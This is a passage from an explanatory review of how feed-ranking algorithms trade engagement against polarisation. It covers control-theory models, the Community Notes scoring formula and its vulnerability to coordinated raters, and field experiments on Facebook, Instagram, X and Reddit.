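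A real account suggestion could work either way. Suppose everyone in the simplified network has five contacts in each camp, all with links of strength 1, and then adds one more from their own camp. If they read more posts as a result, polarisation stays the same. If they read the same number of posts and divide their attention among 11 contacts instead of ten, the total strength of their links to the other camp falls from 5 to about 4.5, and polarisation rises by 19 per cent.

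Replacing a contact is the extreme version, because the old contact loses all of the user's attention. Swapping an opponent for an ally reduces c, and the reverse swap increases it. In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, each accepted suggestion replaced a random contact. This is one reason ordinary suggestions could split that network, even though adding links can't raise conflict in Wang and Kleinberg's model.

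Users and authors may also adapt to the platform's choices. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* describes a model in which ranking affects how many friends people follow and how good the posts are. Ranking made the content people consumed more polarised when the network was fixed, but its effect was less clear when connections and quality could change. Results from a fixed network may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after users adapt.

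### Suggestions that people might accept

In *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2016) looked for the links that would best connect two camps on Twitter, two years before they named the "price of bipartisanship". A link in their networks meant that one user had reposted another. They measured division with the random-walk controversy score, which compares how often a random walk along the links stays in the camp where it started with how often it crosses to the other.

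The most effective links join popular accounts. In a network of two camps, each made up of one star and a very large number of followers who repost only that star, the researchers' formulas give a score of 0.92 with a common setting for the random walk. The score hardly changes if one follower reposts the other camp's star, but it falls to 0.51 if one star reposts the other, because every walk that reaches the reposting star can then continue into the other camp.

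Stars seldom repost their opponents, however. Garimella and colleagues therefore ranked each possible link by the reduction it could be expected to bring:

expected reduction = probability of acceptance × reduction if accepted

The researchers used past behaviour to estimate the probability that one user would repost another. They gave each user a leaning score from −1 to 1, based on the user's position in the repost network, and sorted the scores into ten groups. For each pair of groups, they divided the number of times users in the first had reposted users in the second by the number of times they could have seen those users' posts. When they compared real links with false ones, this method ranked the real link higher 79 per cent of the time. The five other methods they tested did so 60 to 71 per cent of the time.

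With invented numbers, a less effective but likelier link can easily win:

| Suggested repost | Reduction if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitt Romney reposts Barack Obama | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| A conservative blogger reposts a liberal columnist | 0.02 | 2% | 0.0004 |

The blogger's repost would achieve only a fifth as much as Romney's, but it is 20 times as likely to happen, so its expected reduction is four times as large.

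The researchers found a similar pattern in ten real Twitter debates. When they ignored acceptance, the top suggestions for the debate about Obamacare included linking Romney to Obama. When they took acceptance into account, the method chose less famous people. For gun control, it suggested linking an organisation that supported stricter laws to a conservative radio host. The overlap between the users who reposted each side of a suggested pair was also about twice as large, though still only 6 per cent.

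Assuming users accepted every suggestion, the realistic links reduced the controversy score only slightly less than the ideal ones. But nobody received these suggestions, so the study can't show how many people would have accepted them. The probabilities come from posts that people came across in the ordinary way, and users might react differently when a platform recommends an opponent. The estimates also assume that users saw everything posted by the accounts they followed. *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media* (2017) applies the same idea to individual articles, which require less commitment from users than a lasting connection.

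Acceptance also covers only part of what matters to a platform. The gun-control organisation might repost the radio host once and then spend less time on Twitter. To capture that drop in use, a model has to account for engagement separately.

### Rewarding engagement and penalising polarisation

Several recent studies model this trade-off with control theory, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots. In these models, the platform observes users' opinions, recommends content, measures how opinions change and adjusts its next recommendations.

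*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a simple model without a network. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and each recommendation moves the user's opinion part of the way towards the content shown. A platform that maximises only engagement shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If two users start at 0.51 and 0.49 and move a tenth of the way each time, they are at 0.98 and 0.02 after 30 recommendations.

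The platform can slow polarisation by sometimes choosing content at random. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 steps and repeated the simulation 200 times for each level of randomness. More random content lowered both polarisation and engagement, so a company would have to choose a point on the resulting trade-off curve.

Part of the loss comes from choosing posts at random, without regard to relevance. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a platform could instead require a minimum amount of content from each side and then pick the most relevant posts within that limit. A keen gardener might happily read a political opponent's post about the cost of seeds, but a random post from the opponent's side could be about anything.

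Accounting for users' influence on one another can also help. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) designed a platform that does this while learning from users' clicks. In simulations based on Friedkin and Johnsen's model, it reduced polarisation substantially while keeping engagement high. How much engagement a platform loses by reducing polarisation therefore depends partly on how well it chooses what to show, so a large loss under a crude method doesn't prove that every method would lose as much.

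*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) combines all of the platform's aims in one cost function, which the platform tries to minimise over time. Engagement lowers the cost, while polarisation raises it. The cost also rises when the platform moves people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold, recommends content too forcefully, or gives neighbours in the network very different recommendations.

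For a single user whose opinion would otherwise be neutral, the cost at any moment is

cost = p × x² − e × x × u + f × u²

where x is the user's opinion and u is the recommendation, both of which can be positive or negative. The weight p covers the penalties for polarisation and for moving the user, e is the reward for engagement and f is the penalty for forceful recommendations. The product x × u is large when the user and the content are on the same side, so it stands in for engagement.

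For any given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = e × x / 2f. The cost is then

(p − e²/4f) × x²

If p and f are both 1, the platform has a reason to avoid extreme opinions when e is below 2 and benefits from them when e is above 2. With e at 1, the cost is 0.75x², which rises as users become more extreme, while with e at 3 it is −1.25x², which falls. Because the formula squares e, doubling the reward for engagement requires four times the penalty on polarisation to keep the same balance.

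For whole networks, Mariano and Frasca proved that a similar condition on the weights guarantees a stable solution. When it fails, the mathematically optimal policy can let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no optimal policy because any policy can be slightly improved. Mariano and Frasca describe more of these failures in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), which adds a penalty for recommendations far from a user's current opinion. This makes the feed less jarring but also discourages the platform from showing people opposing views.

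In this cost function, polarisation is the squared distance from neutral, so a network in which everyone holds the same extreme opinion counts as highly polarised. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, with the definition that Wang and Kleinberg use, the same network has no polarisation, so reducing one kind doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

Such a system would also need a lot of information, because the best recommendation for one user generally depends on the opinions of everyone else in the network. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) designed versions that use information about fewer people but perform somewhat worse. Even these need a numerical value for each user's opinion on each topic, which a real platform would have to estimate from behaviour.

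### How the trade-off depends on what people engage with

All of these control models treat agreement as engagement. They calculate it by multiplying the user's opinion by the content's position, which also assumes that people with more extreme opinions engage more with content they agree with. A user at 0.2 who sees content at 1 produces engagement of 0.2, while a user at 1 produces five times as much from the same content, so the platform gains by making people more extreme. If engagement depended only on how close the content was to the user's opinion, a moderate reading moderate posts would be as engaged as a partisan reading partisan ones, and the platform would have no reason to change either one's opinion.

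The product also needs a scale centred on zero. On the scale from 0 to 1 that De Pasquale and colleagues use in their example, a user at 0 who sees content at 0 agrees with it completely but produces no engagement.

Other ways of modelling engagement can lead to different remedies. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) let simulated users like, dislike or ignore a post and decide how long to watch it. Polarisation fell when the platform also recommended posts based on their popularity with other users. Offering neutral content also reduced polarisation when the available posts covered only a few positions. Platforms already promote popular posts to gain engagement, so they may not lose much engagement by reducing polarisation this way.

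De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content they find offensive or enraging, as the research on replies on X suggests. Such engagement could reverse the slope of their trade-off curve. Suppose Ann's platform shows her posts at 1, which she agrees with, and posts at −1, which she opposes. She responds to 30 per cent of the posts she agrees with, and her opinion settles around the average of the posts she sees. The table shows her overall response rate if she responds to 10 per cent or 40 per cent of the posts she opposes.

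| Share of opposing posts | Ann's opinion | Response rate if she ignores most opponents | Response rate if she argues with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 26% | 32% |

A user's opinion becomes more moderate by the same amount whether she scrolls past her opponents or argues with them, but the platform loses engagement if she scrolls past and gains it if she argues. The two cases have the same network and recommendation method, and differ only in the assumption about what she responds to.

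The gain could be misleading, because the example assumes that Ann moves towards everything she reads. If a post makes her angry enough to reply, it may well push her the other way, and the platform would then gain engagement by making her more extreme. These models also leave out how warmly people feel about the other side. Ann could move from 1.0 to 0.6 on gun control while liking her opponents less after every argument, and the models would show only her more moderate opinion.

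## Ranking posts by approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other, or that software predicts would win it. An engagement formula, by contrast, rewards a post if a user argues with it and gives no extra credit if Democrats and Republicans both approve of it.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) generalised the idea in *Bridging Systems*. They use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, whether in a social media feed, an online consultation or a facilitated meeting. All of these direct people's attention, and politicians, journalists and ordinary users learn to produce whatever attracts it. A platform that wants less outrage therefore has to reward something else. Giving more weight to bridging necessarily means giving less to engagement, but Ovadya and Thorburn leave open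 how much the two conflict in practice.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) identifies the usual measure as "diverse approval", which ranks an item by how much groups that normally disagree each approve of it. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans like a post attacking the gun lobby, while 60 per cent of each party like a post about safe gun storage. A feed that predicts likes would show Democrats the attack first. A feed that ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates would show everyone the gun storage post first, because its lower rate is 60 per cent and the attack's is 10 per cent.

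Ranking by approval from both sides rewards individual posts, so it doesn't necessarily help a bipartisan account like the teacher's, whose articles may each please only one side. To reward accounts, a platform would have to look at their record over many posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that one research group has published a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts drew likes from members of both parties.

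### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik and colleagues worked at Twitter, where they built the bridging algorithm behind what is now Community Notes. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

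The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as

rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level reflects how readily contributors as a whole rate notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how generously one person rates. The product of the viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it determines whether the note passes.

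The software has no data on which party a rater supports. It fits all the values together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. As a result, people who consistently rate notes alike get similar viewpoint values.

An example shows why this differs from averaging. Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and the general level and rater terms are zero. Ten people rate a note about crime and ten rate a note about wages.

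| Note | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wages | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

For the crime note, the note term plus the viewpoint must equal 1 to match the nine approvals, and the note term minus the viewpoint must equal 0 to match the rejection, so both are 0.5. For the wages note, the sum and the difference must both equal 0.8, so the viewpoint is zero and the note term is 0.8. The wages note therefore ranks higher, even though the crime note has the higher average. In effect, the note term averages the two sides' approval rates, however many raters each side has.

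That gives the lone dissenter a lot of influence. If this person had approved of the crime note too, the note's term would have jumped from 0.5 to 1. The real algorithm guards against such thin evidence by penalising large values, a technique called regularisation. It penalises the note term five times as strongly as the viewpoints, so it attributes approval to the note's general appeal only when a shared viewpoint can't explain it.

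Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on the note term now works like about nine extra ratings of zero. In the example, penalties of this size give the crime note a score of 0.21 and the wages note 0.42. Even with unanimous approval, the crime note would score only 0.34, because only one of its raters comes from the other side.

X's main scorer requires a note term of at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022. It also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, along with further conditions such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. With the penalties, the wages note would meet the two numerical thresholds and the crime note would fail both. The software recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after it is written. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

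Before adopting the algorithm, Twitter showed a note on a post only if at least 84 per cent of the note's ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues compared the two methods in a survey experiment in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the new type of algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the old rule. The researchers also used this survey to choose among candidate algorithms, so the 41 per cent figure may be partly due to luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26 per cent.

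Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the notes selected for approval from both sides somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. But the gain in perceived helpfulness over the other selection methods was larger among Republicans (about ten percentage points) than among Democrats (about three).

### The record of Community Notes

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published only 91,670 of them, or 10.7 per cent, according to Laprevotte's data. The rate has hardly changed since the programme's early years. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X displayed 10.0 per cent of notes from November 2022 to July 2024, and that 30.2 per cent of the displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings arrived.

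Notes in less common languages are rated helpful less often. *Community Notes* (2025) compared languages and found that an average of 10.9 per cent of notes were rated helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, though only 5.83 per cent were in Polish. The average was 7.34 per cent in languages with 100 to 999 notes. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none rated helpful.

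The notes that pass often arrive late. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post typically collects half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. Studies that Laprevotte reviews found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent, but usually appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement. If the reduction applies only to the last fifth of reshares, a note prevents about 9 to 12 per cent of the total. This may help explain why another study in the review found that notes had only limited effects on engagement with misinformation across the platform.

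Writing more notes won't necessarily help, because people still have to rate them. Eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. Arora and colleagues argue that the shortage has moved from writers to raters, and they propose reusing notes when the same claim turns up again. Of 340 claims with helpful notes on X, they found 140 repeated on Bluesky, a rival network. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after X had published a note.

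Meta introduced its own version in the United States in 2025, starting from X's published algorithm. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a system that looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree. It judges them only by their past ratings, and a contributor must rate ten notes before their ratings count. Citing a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board, Laprevotte reports that only 6 per cent of proposed notes were published and that the system seemed too slow and too open to manipulation to expand to more countries.

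Meta announced in September that it would expand Community Notes to 16 Latin American countries. It said that its American notes appeared on twice as many posts a day as its former fact-checking programme had covered. But the notes often miss the posts that professionals check. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that of the posts the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, only 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram had a corrective note, compared with 20.5 per cent of those on X. After the US midterms, Mantzarlis concluded in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026) that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

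### From notes to ordinary posts

A note is meant only to help readers understand a post. People share ordinary posts for many reasons, so it is less obvious what approval from both sides should mean for a joke, a complaint or a holiday photo.

X began testing this in June 2025 with a small group of Community Notes contributors in the United States, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). X used early likes to find posts that might appeal to people with different perspectives. It then asked selected contributors for their opinions, including whether a post was funny or helped unify people on a polarising subject. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm.

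The ratings did not affect a post's reach, according to Social Media Today, though X said it might one day use them to "spotlight" posts. In an update that July, quoted by The Express Tribune, X still called the project a pilot with a small, random group. X's August 2026 code still ranks the main feed by predicted engagement.

Meta went further with comments, and in 2021 began to favour those that received positive engagement from a diverse range of users, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). Its internal experiments had found that this led to less polarising content, fewer views of bullying comments and fewer violations of its rules. Favouring people who had a history of writing widely approved posts also brought gains. Rewarding an account's record in this way could offset the price of bipartisanship, although the account would need posts that both sides liked,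 not just a mixture of sources.

### Predicting approval from the text

A platform that waits for ratings can't promote a post in its first minutes, when promotion matters most. Software can instead predict from the text whether both sides would approve, even before anyone has seen the post. This doesn't require anyone's political history.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used two forms of prediction in an experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment's five alternative feeds together slightly reduced affective polarisation. In one feed, a language model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Posts on political or social issues that passed replaced others on such issues. Another feed used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, to score posts for qualities such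 as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and moved the highest-scoring posts up.

Jigsaw's classifiers measure how people write, not whether both sides approve of a post. A calm, well-reasoned case for banning abortion could score highly and still annoy most Democrats, while a rude joke about airline fees could score badly even if both sides liked it.

Asking the model directly about approval avoids this problem but relies on the model's picture of the two parties. Its "average Republican" may be a stereotype, as the simulated voters were in Larooij and Törnberg's experiment. Opinions can also change after the model's training ends, so a proposal that both parties once supported may have become divisive. Readers react to the author as well as the words. A model given only the text of a conservative post by Liz Cheney, whom Republicans on Twitter treated like a Democrat, could badly overestimate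 its appeal to them.

Frontline's inconclusive advertising tests suggest that such predictions can be weak. Users could also learn to score higher with a classifier by adding curious-sounding questions to partisan posts. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* suggests combining judgements of content with evidence about who approves of it. For example, a platform could rely on predictions for the first hour and then correct them as real ratings come in.

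### Whether agreement makes feeds bland

Critics worry that bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that both parties like, would fill feeds with harmless material and push politics out. A recipe for banana bread is more likely to please both parties than an argument about immigration.

To rank highly, a post needs approval from both parties, not just a lack of objections. If only 5 per cent of each party like a banana bread recipe, it ranks below a post about border policy that 30 per cent of each party like. A platform can also compare political posts only with one another. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, a post about a political or social issue could be replaced only by another post about such an issue, not by a recipe.

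Ovadya and Thorburn also argue that bridging should make conflict more constructive without making everyone think alike. A conservative might write about immigration in a way that liberals find fair and informative, even if it doesn't change their minds. This works only if people are willing to approve of posts they disagree with. A like button doesn't distinguish "I agree" from "this is a fair argument", so the question a platform asks matters. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, which at least invites them to make the distinction.

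Some valuable posts would still rank low. An accurate report of corruption in one party may please that party's opponents much more than its supporters, and a ranking based on approval from both sides would favour a gentler version. A platform might therefore prefer to make such approval one term in its formula, alongside relevance and the reliability of the source.

### Silence on divisive issues

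Accurate notes can fail for the same reason. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, examined false claims about the 2026 midterms on X and found that 93.1 per cent had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that she worried about Meta's programme because "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

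*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends requiring agreement between the two sides. A correction helps most if it persuades the people who were likely to believe the false claim, and approval from their side is evidence that it might. If Republicans reject a note on a Republican's post, publishing it anyway may do little to change Republican minds. However, a note can also inform people who haven't taken a side, and they don't get to see it when raters from the two sides disagree.

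Even without disagreement, a post may have no published note because nobody wrote one or too few people rated it. Because the penalty acts like nine ratings of zero, a note whose ratings average 0.6, after allowing for raters' generosity and viewpoints, needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. If they average 0.5, it needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition of the main scorer except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would eventually have passed if further ratings had resembled the existing ones. Among the older notes in that third, 44.3 per cent got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

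Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support from each side is at least as strong as that for five notes X had already published, and the opposition to it is no stronger. Applied to past data, the full rule, which has further safeguards, would have added 35,945 notes to X's 91,670. To check their quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86 per cent of these ratings were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 91 per cent for the notes X published. A platform can therefore publish more notes while still requiring agreement, with a modest loss of quality, but the rule doesn't help with notes that the two sides really do see differently.

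A note that misses the threshold stays hidden, but a feed always has to show something next. When the sides disagree on an issue, bridging-based ranking would therefore put the less divisive posts about it first, or posts about something else, without silencing the issue.

### Coordinated raters

The formula protects well against a crowd from one side trying to promote a note. In the simplified example without penalties, if 9,000 more people at +1 approved of the crime note, it would still score 0.5 and its viewpoint would still be too far from zero.

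Blocking a note is easier, because opponents need to lower approval on only one side. With the penalties, the wages note started at 0.42. Two more rejections from one side would lower it to 0.39, below the threshold. Notes that X publishes have a median of 57 ratings, so blocking one usually takes more people, but some groups can easily find enough. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that X had published beneath a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The account that made the claim asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about 24 hours. The Tow Center, a research centre for digital journalism, found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another. The appeals may not have caused every change in a note's status, since new ratings can also come from people who disagree with the note on their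 own.

The original algorithm tried to limit such campaigns by ignoring unreliable raters. At least 66 per cent of a person's early ratings had to match the labels that notes provisionally received, and the filters together removed about half of all raters. Such filtering makes a crude campaign harder, but it can also exclude someone who honestly disagrees with the majority. It offers less protection against patient manipulators, who can build a good record by rating uncontroversial notes sensibly for months. They can also pretend to belong to the other side, because the software infers viewpoints from past ratings.

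Changing the rule may reduce one weakness but worsen another. In Laprevotte's tests, adding the proposed rule to X's system reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could block from 24.4 to 5.6 per cent. But the share that five accounts could get published rose from 4.0 to 17.7 per cent. A feed would probably attract more manipulation than notes do, because a place near the top brings money as well as influence.

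### One main line of disagreement

The formula assigns each rater a single viewpoint, so it can account for only one kind of divide. Suppose the viewpoints in the example represent party, and the wages note's ten raters include eight people from cities and two from the countryside, one in each party. All eight city raters approve the note and both rural raters reject it. The note still has four approvals out of five on each side, so it scores 0.8 and counts as having broad appeal, although every rural rater opposes it.

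Wojcik and colleagues chose one dimension partly because they had little data. A second dimension reduced the typical error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret. They expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew, but the main scorer that Laprevotte describes in 2026 still uses one dimension.

The software learns the single dimension from the ratings, so it doesn't have to be left against right. In Germany, for example, an algorithm trained on Twitter users' ratings might find the divide between governing parties and populists. It would still find only the strongest divide. Other divides may matter just as much in a country with several parties, or on an issue such as housing that splits each party by age.

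*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes an alternative to the note term, which is to require approval from several groups separately. This would catch the rural objections but require many more ratings. If each group needed at least five raters, two parties would need ten people, or 20 if each party were split into urban and rural members. Many notes on X already fail because too few people rate them.

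## Field experiments that measured polarisation and engagement together

Field experiments can measure how people react to a different feed, whereas modellers have to assume it. Some experiments record both attitudes and engagement, though the early ones concentrated on attitudes.

### Showing people the other side

Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing political side, and the researchers checked during the month that people were reading them. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), they reported that Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change was not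 statistically significant.

In a similar experiment on Facebook, Ro'ee Levy offered people subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, whose posts could then appear in their feeds. According to *Social media, news consumption, and polarization*, published in 2021, news from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 0.96 points on the feeling thermometer, or 0.03 standard deviations.

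The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different kinds of polarisation. Bail and colleagues asked about policy, so their result concerns ideological polarisation, while Levy's main result concerns affective polarisation. Levy also asked about political opinions and found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed them.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that the material differed too. Opposing politicians often write posts to attack the reader's party, while an opposing newspaper also carries stories that attack nobody, such as a report on a flood. Levy's participants could also decline the outlets they were offered, while Bail and colleagues paid people to keep reading. The studies differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most.

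Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. The effect was therefore small because people saw few of these posts, and a platform could show more of them by changing its ranking. Neither experiment was designed to measure how much engagement the platform would lose by doing so.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

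Researchers working with Meta measured both sides of the trade-off during the 2020 presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting users from the ordinary Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological ones for three months. They published the results in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

People spent less time on the chronological feeds. The control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37 per cent more, or about 21 per cent less than the control group. On Instagram, the drop was about 11 per cent. Yet neither affective polarisation nor polarisation on issues changed detectably.

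A platform can therefore lose a lot of engagement without reducing polarisation. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language and more posts from sources with politically mixed audiences. But it contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so some of its effects may have cancelled out.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, also published in 2023, describes a parallel experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. None of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity, changed detectably.

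Much of what disappeared from these feeds was probably not political. Like-minded sources supplied most of what Americans saw on Facebook, but political information and news made up only a small fraction of it. If a Democrat sees fewer holiday photos from her Democratic cousin, her feed becomes less like-minded, but she has no new reason to think better of Republicans.

Two other Meta experiments, one limiting reshared posts and the other removing political adverts, also found no detectable effect on polarisation. The samples were large, so the experiments would probably have detected a big effect. But each experiment changed individual users' feeds for a few months while their friends, the accounts they followed and the election campaign stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following accounts they had discovered through X's algorithm, so switching an algorithm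 off may not undo its earlier influence.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group saw Facebook's usual ranking for only part of the chronological feed experiment. The experiments show that the feed changes they tested had little effect in those months, but they can't show what would have happened if Facebook had never ranked its feed.

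### Moving hostile posts on X

A platform can also target hostile posts directly, whichever side they come from. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's cooperation. Their browser extension intercepted people's For You feeds, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

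In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment. All were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5 per cent of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserted hostile posts that matched the reader's politics into others. Each group had its own control group.

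People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar in both parties. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

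One of the two changes cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91 per cent, while the other raised it by only 23 per cent. A few extra attacks on the other party may therefore do about as much harm as removing nearly all hostile posts does good, but the confidence intervals are too wide to establish this.

Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about five points out of 100 and sadness by nearly four in short surveys inside the feed, but a survey the day after the experiment showed no clear change in either emotion. The change in warmth towards the other party did appear in that later survey, though Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows how long it lasts.

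In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. That is weak evidence that showing people fewer hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement. People who saw fewer of them liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. If those differences were real, the like rate would have fallen by 16 per cent and the repost rate by 38 per cent, which a platform would notice.

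Accounts of the published version do report some loss of engagement. According to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes, and calls the reduction in engagement slight. X would probably lose a little engagement by hiding most hostile political posts, at least in the first week.

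### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, gives a more direct estimate of the cost of removing toxic material. Their browser extension hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts. The number of adverts seen is more closely tied to a platform's income than likes are, so this is some of the best evidence that a less toxic feed can cost a platform money.

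The users also posted less toxic material themselves, so a platform that hid toxic posts from everyone might have fewer to hide later. The experiment can't show how large this effect would be, because the people each participant interacted with still saw the ordinary feed.

Hiding toxicity also differs from reducing polarisation, since toxic posts needn't be political and partisan attacks can be polite. A platform might keep more of its users' time if it hid only partisan attacks and replaced them with well-chosen posts.

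### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested replacements as well as removals. They invited researchers to propose alternative feed-ranking methods, or rankers, which a panel of judges evaluated. The experiment included three of the proposed rankers and two chosen by the organisers that used Jigsaw's classifiers for constructive writing.

- *Uprank Bridging* moved constructive posts and comments up.
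- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved insults, threats and expressions of moral outrage down.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradicted expectations about the parties, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value.
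- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied leanings, matched to topics in the user's feed. They made up no more than 15 per cent of the posts a user saw in a day.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one ranker or to the control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking. A browser extension changed the participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. About 17,000 Americans installed it, and the final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Each ranker had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 users.

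The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had the new feeds for less than six months before the last survey. The two Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September. The others started in early October on Reddit and X, and on 21 October on Facebook. The first follow-up survey began on 29 October, eight days after the Facebook launch, and the last took place in mid-January. The main estimate of polarisation combines both surveys, so it mixes early reactions with the effects of three or four months' use.

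### A small fall in polarisation

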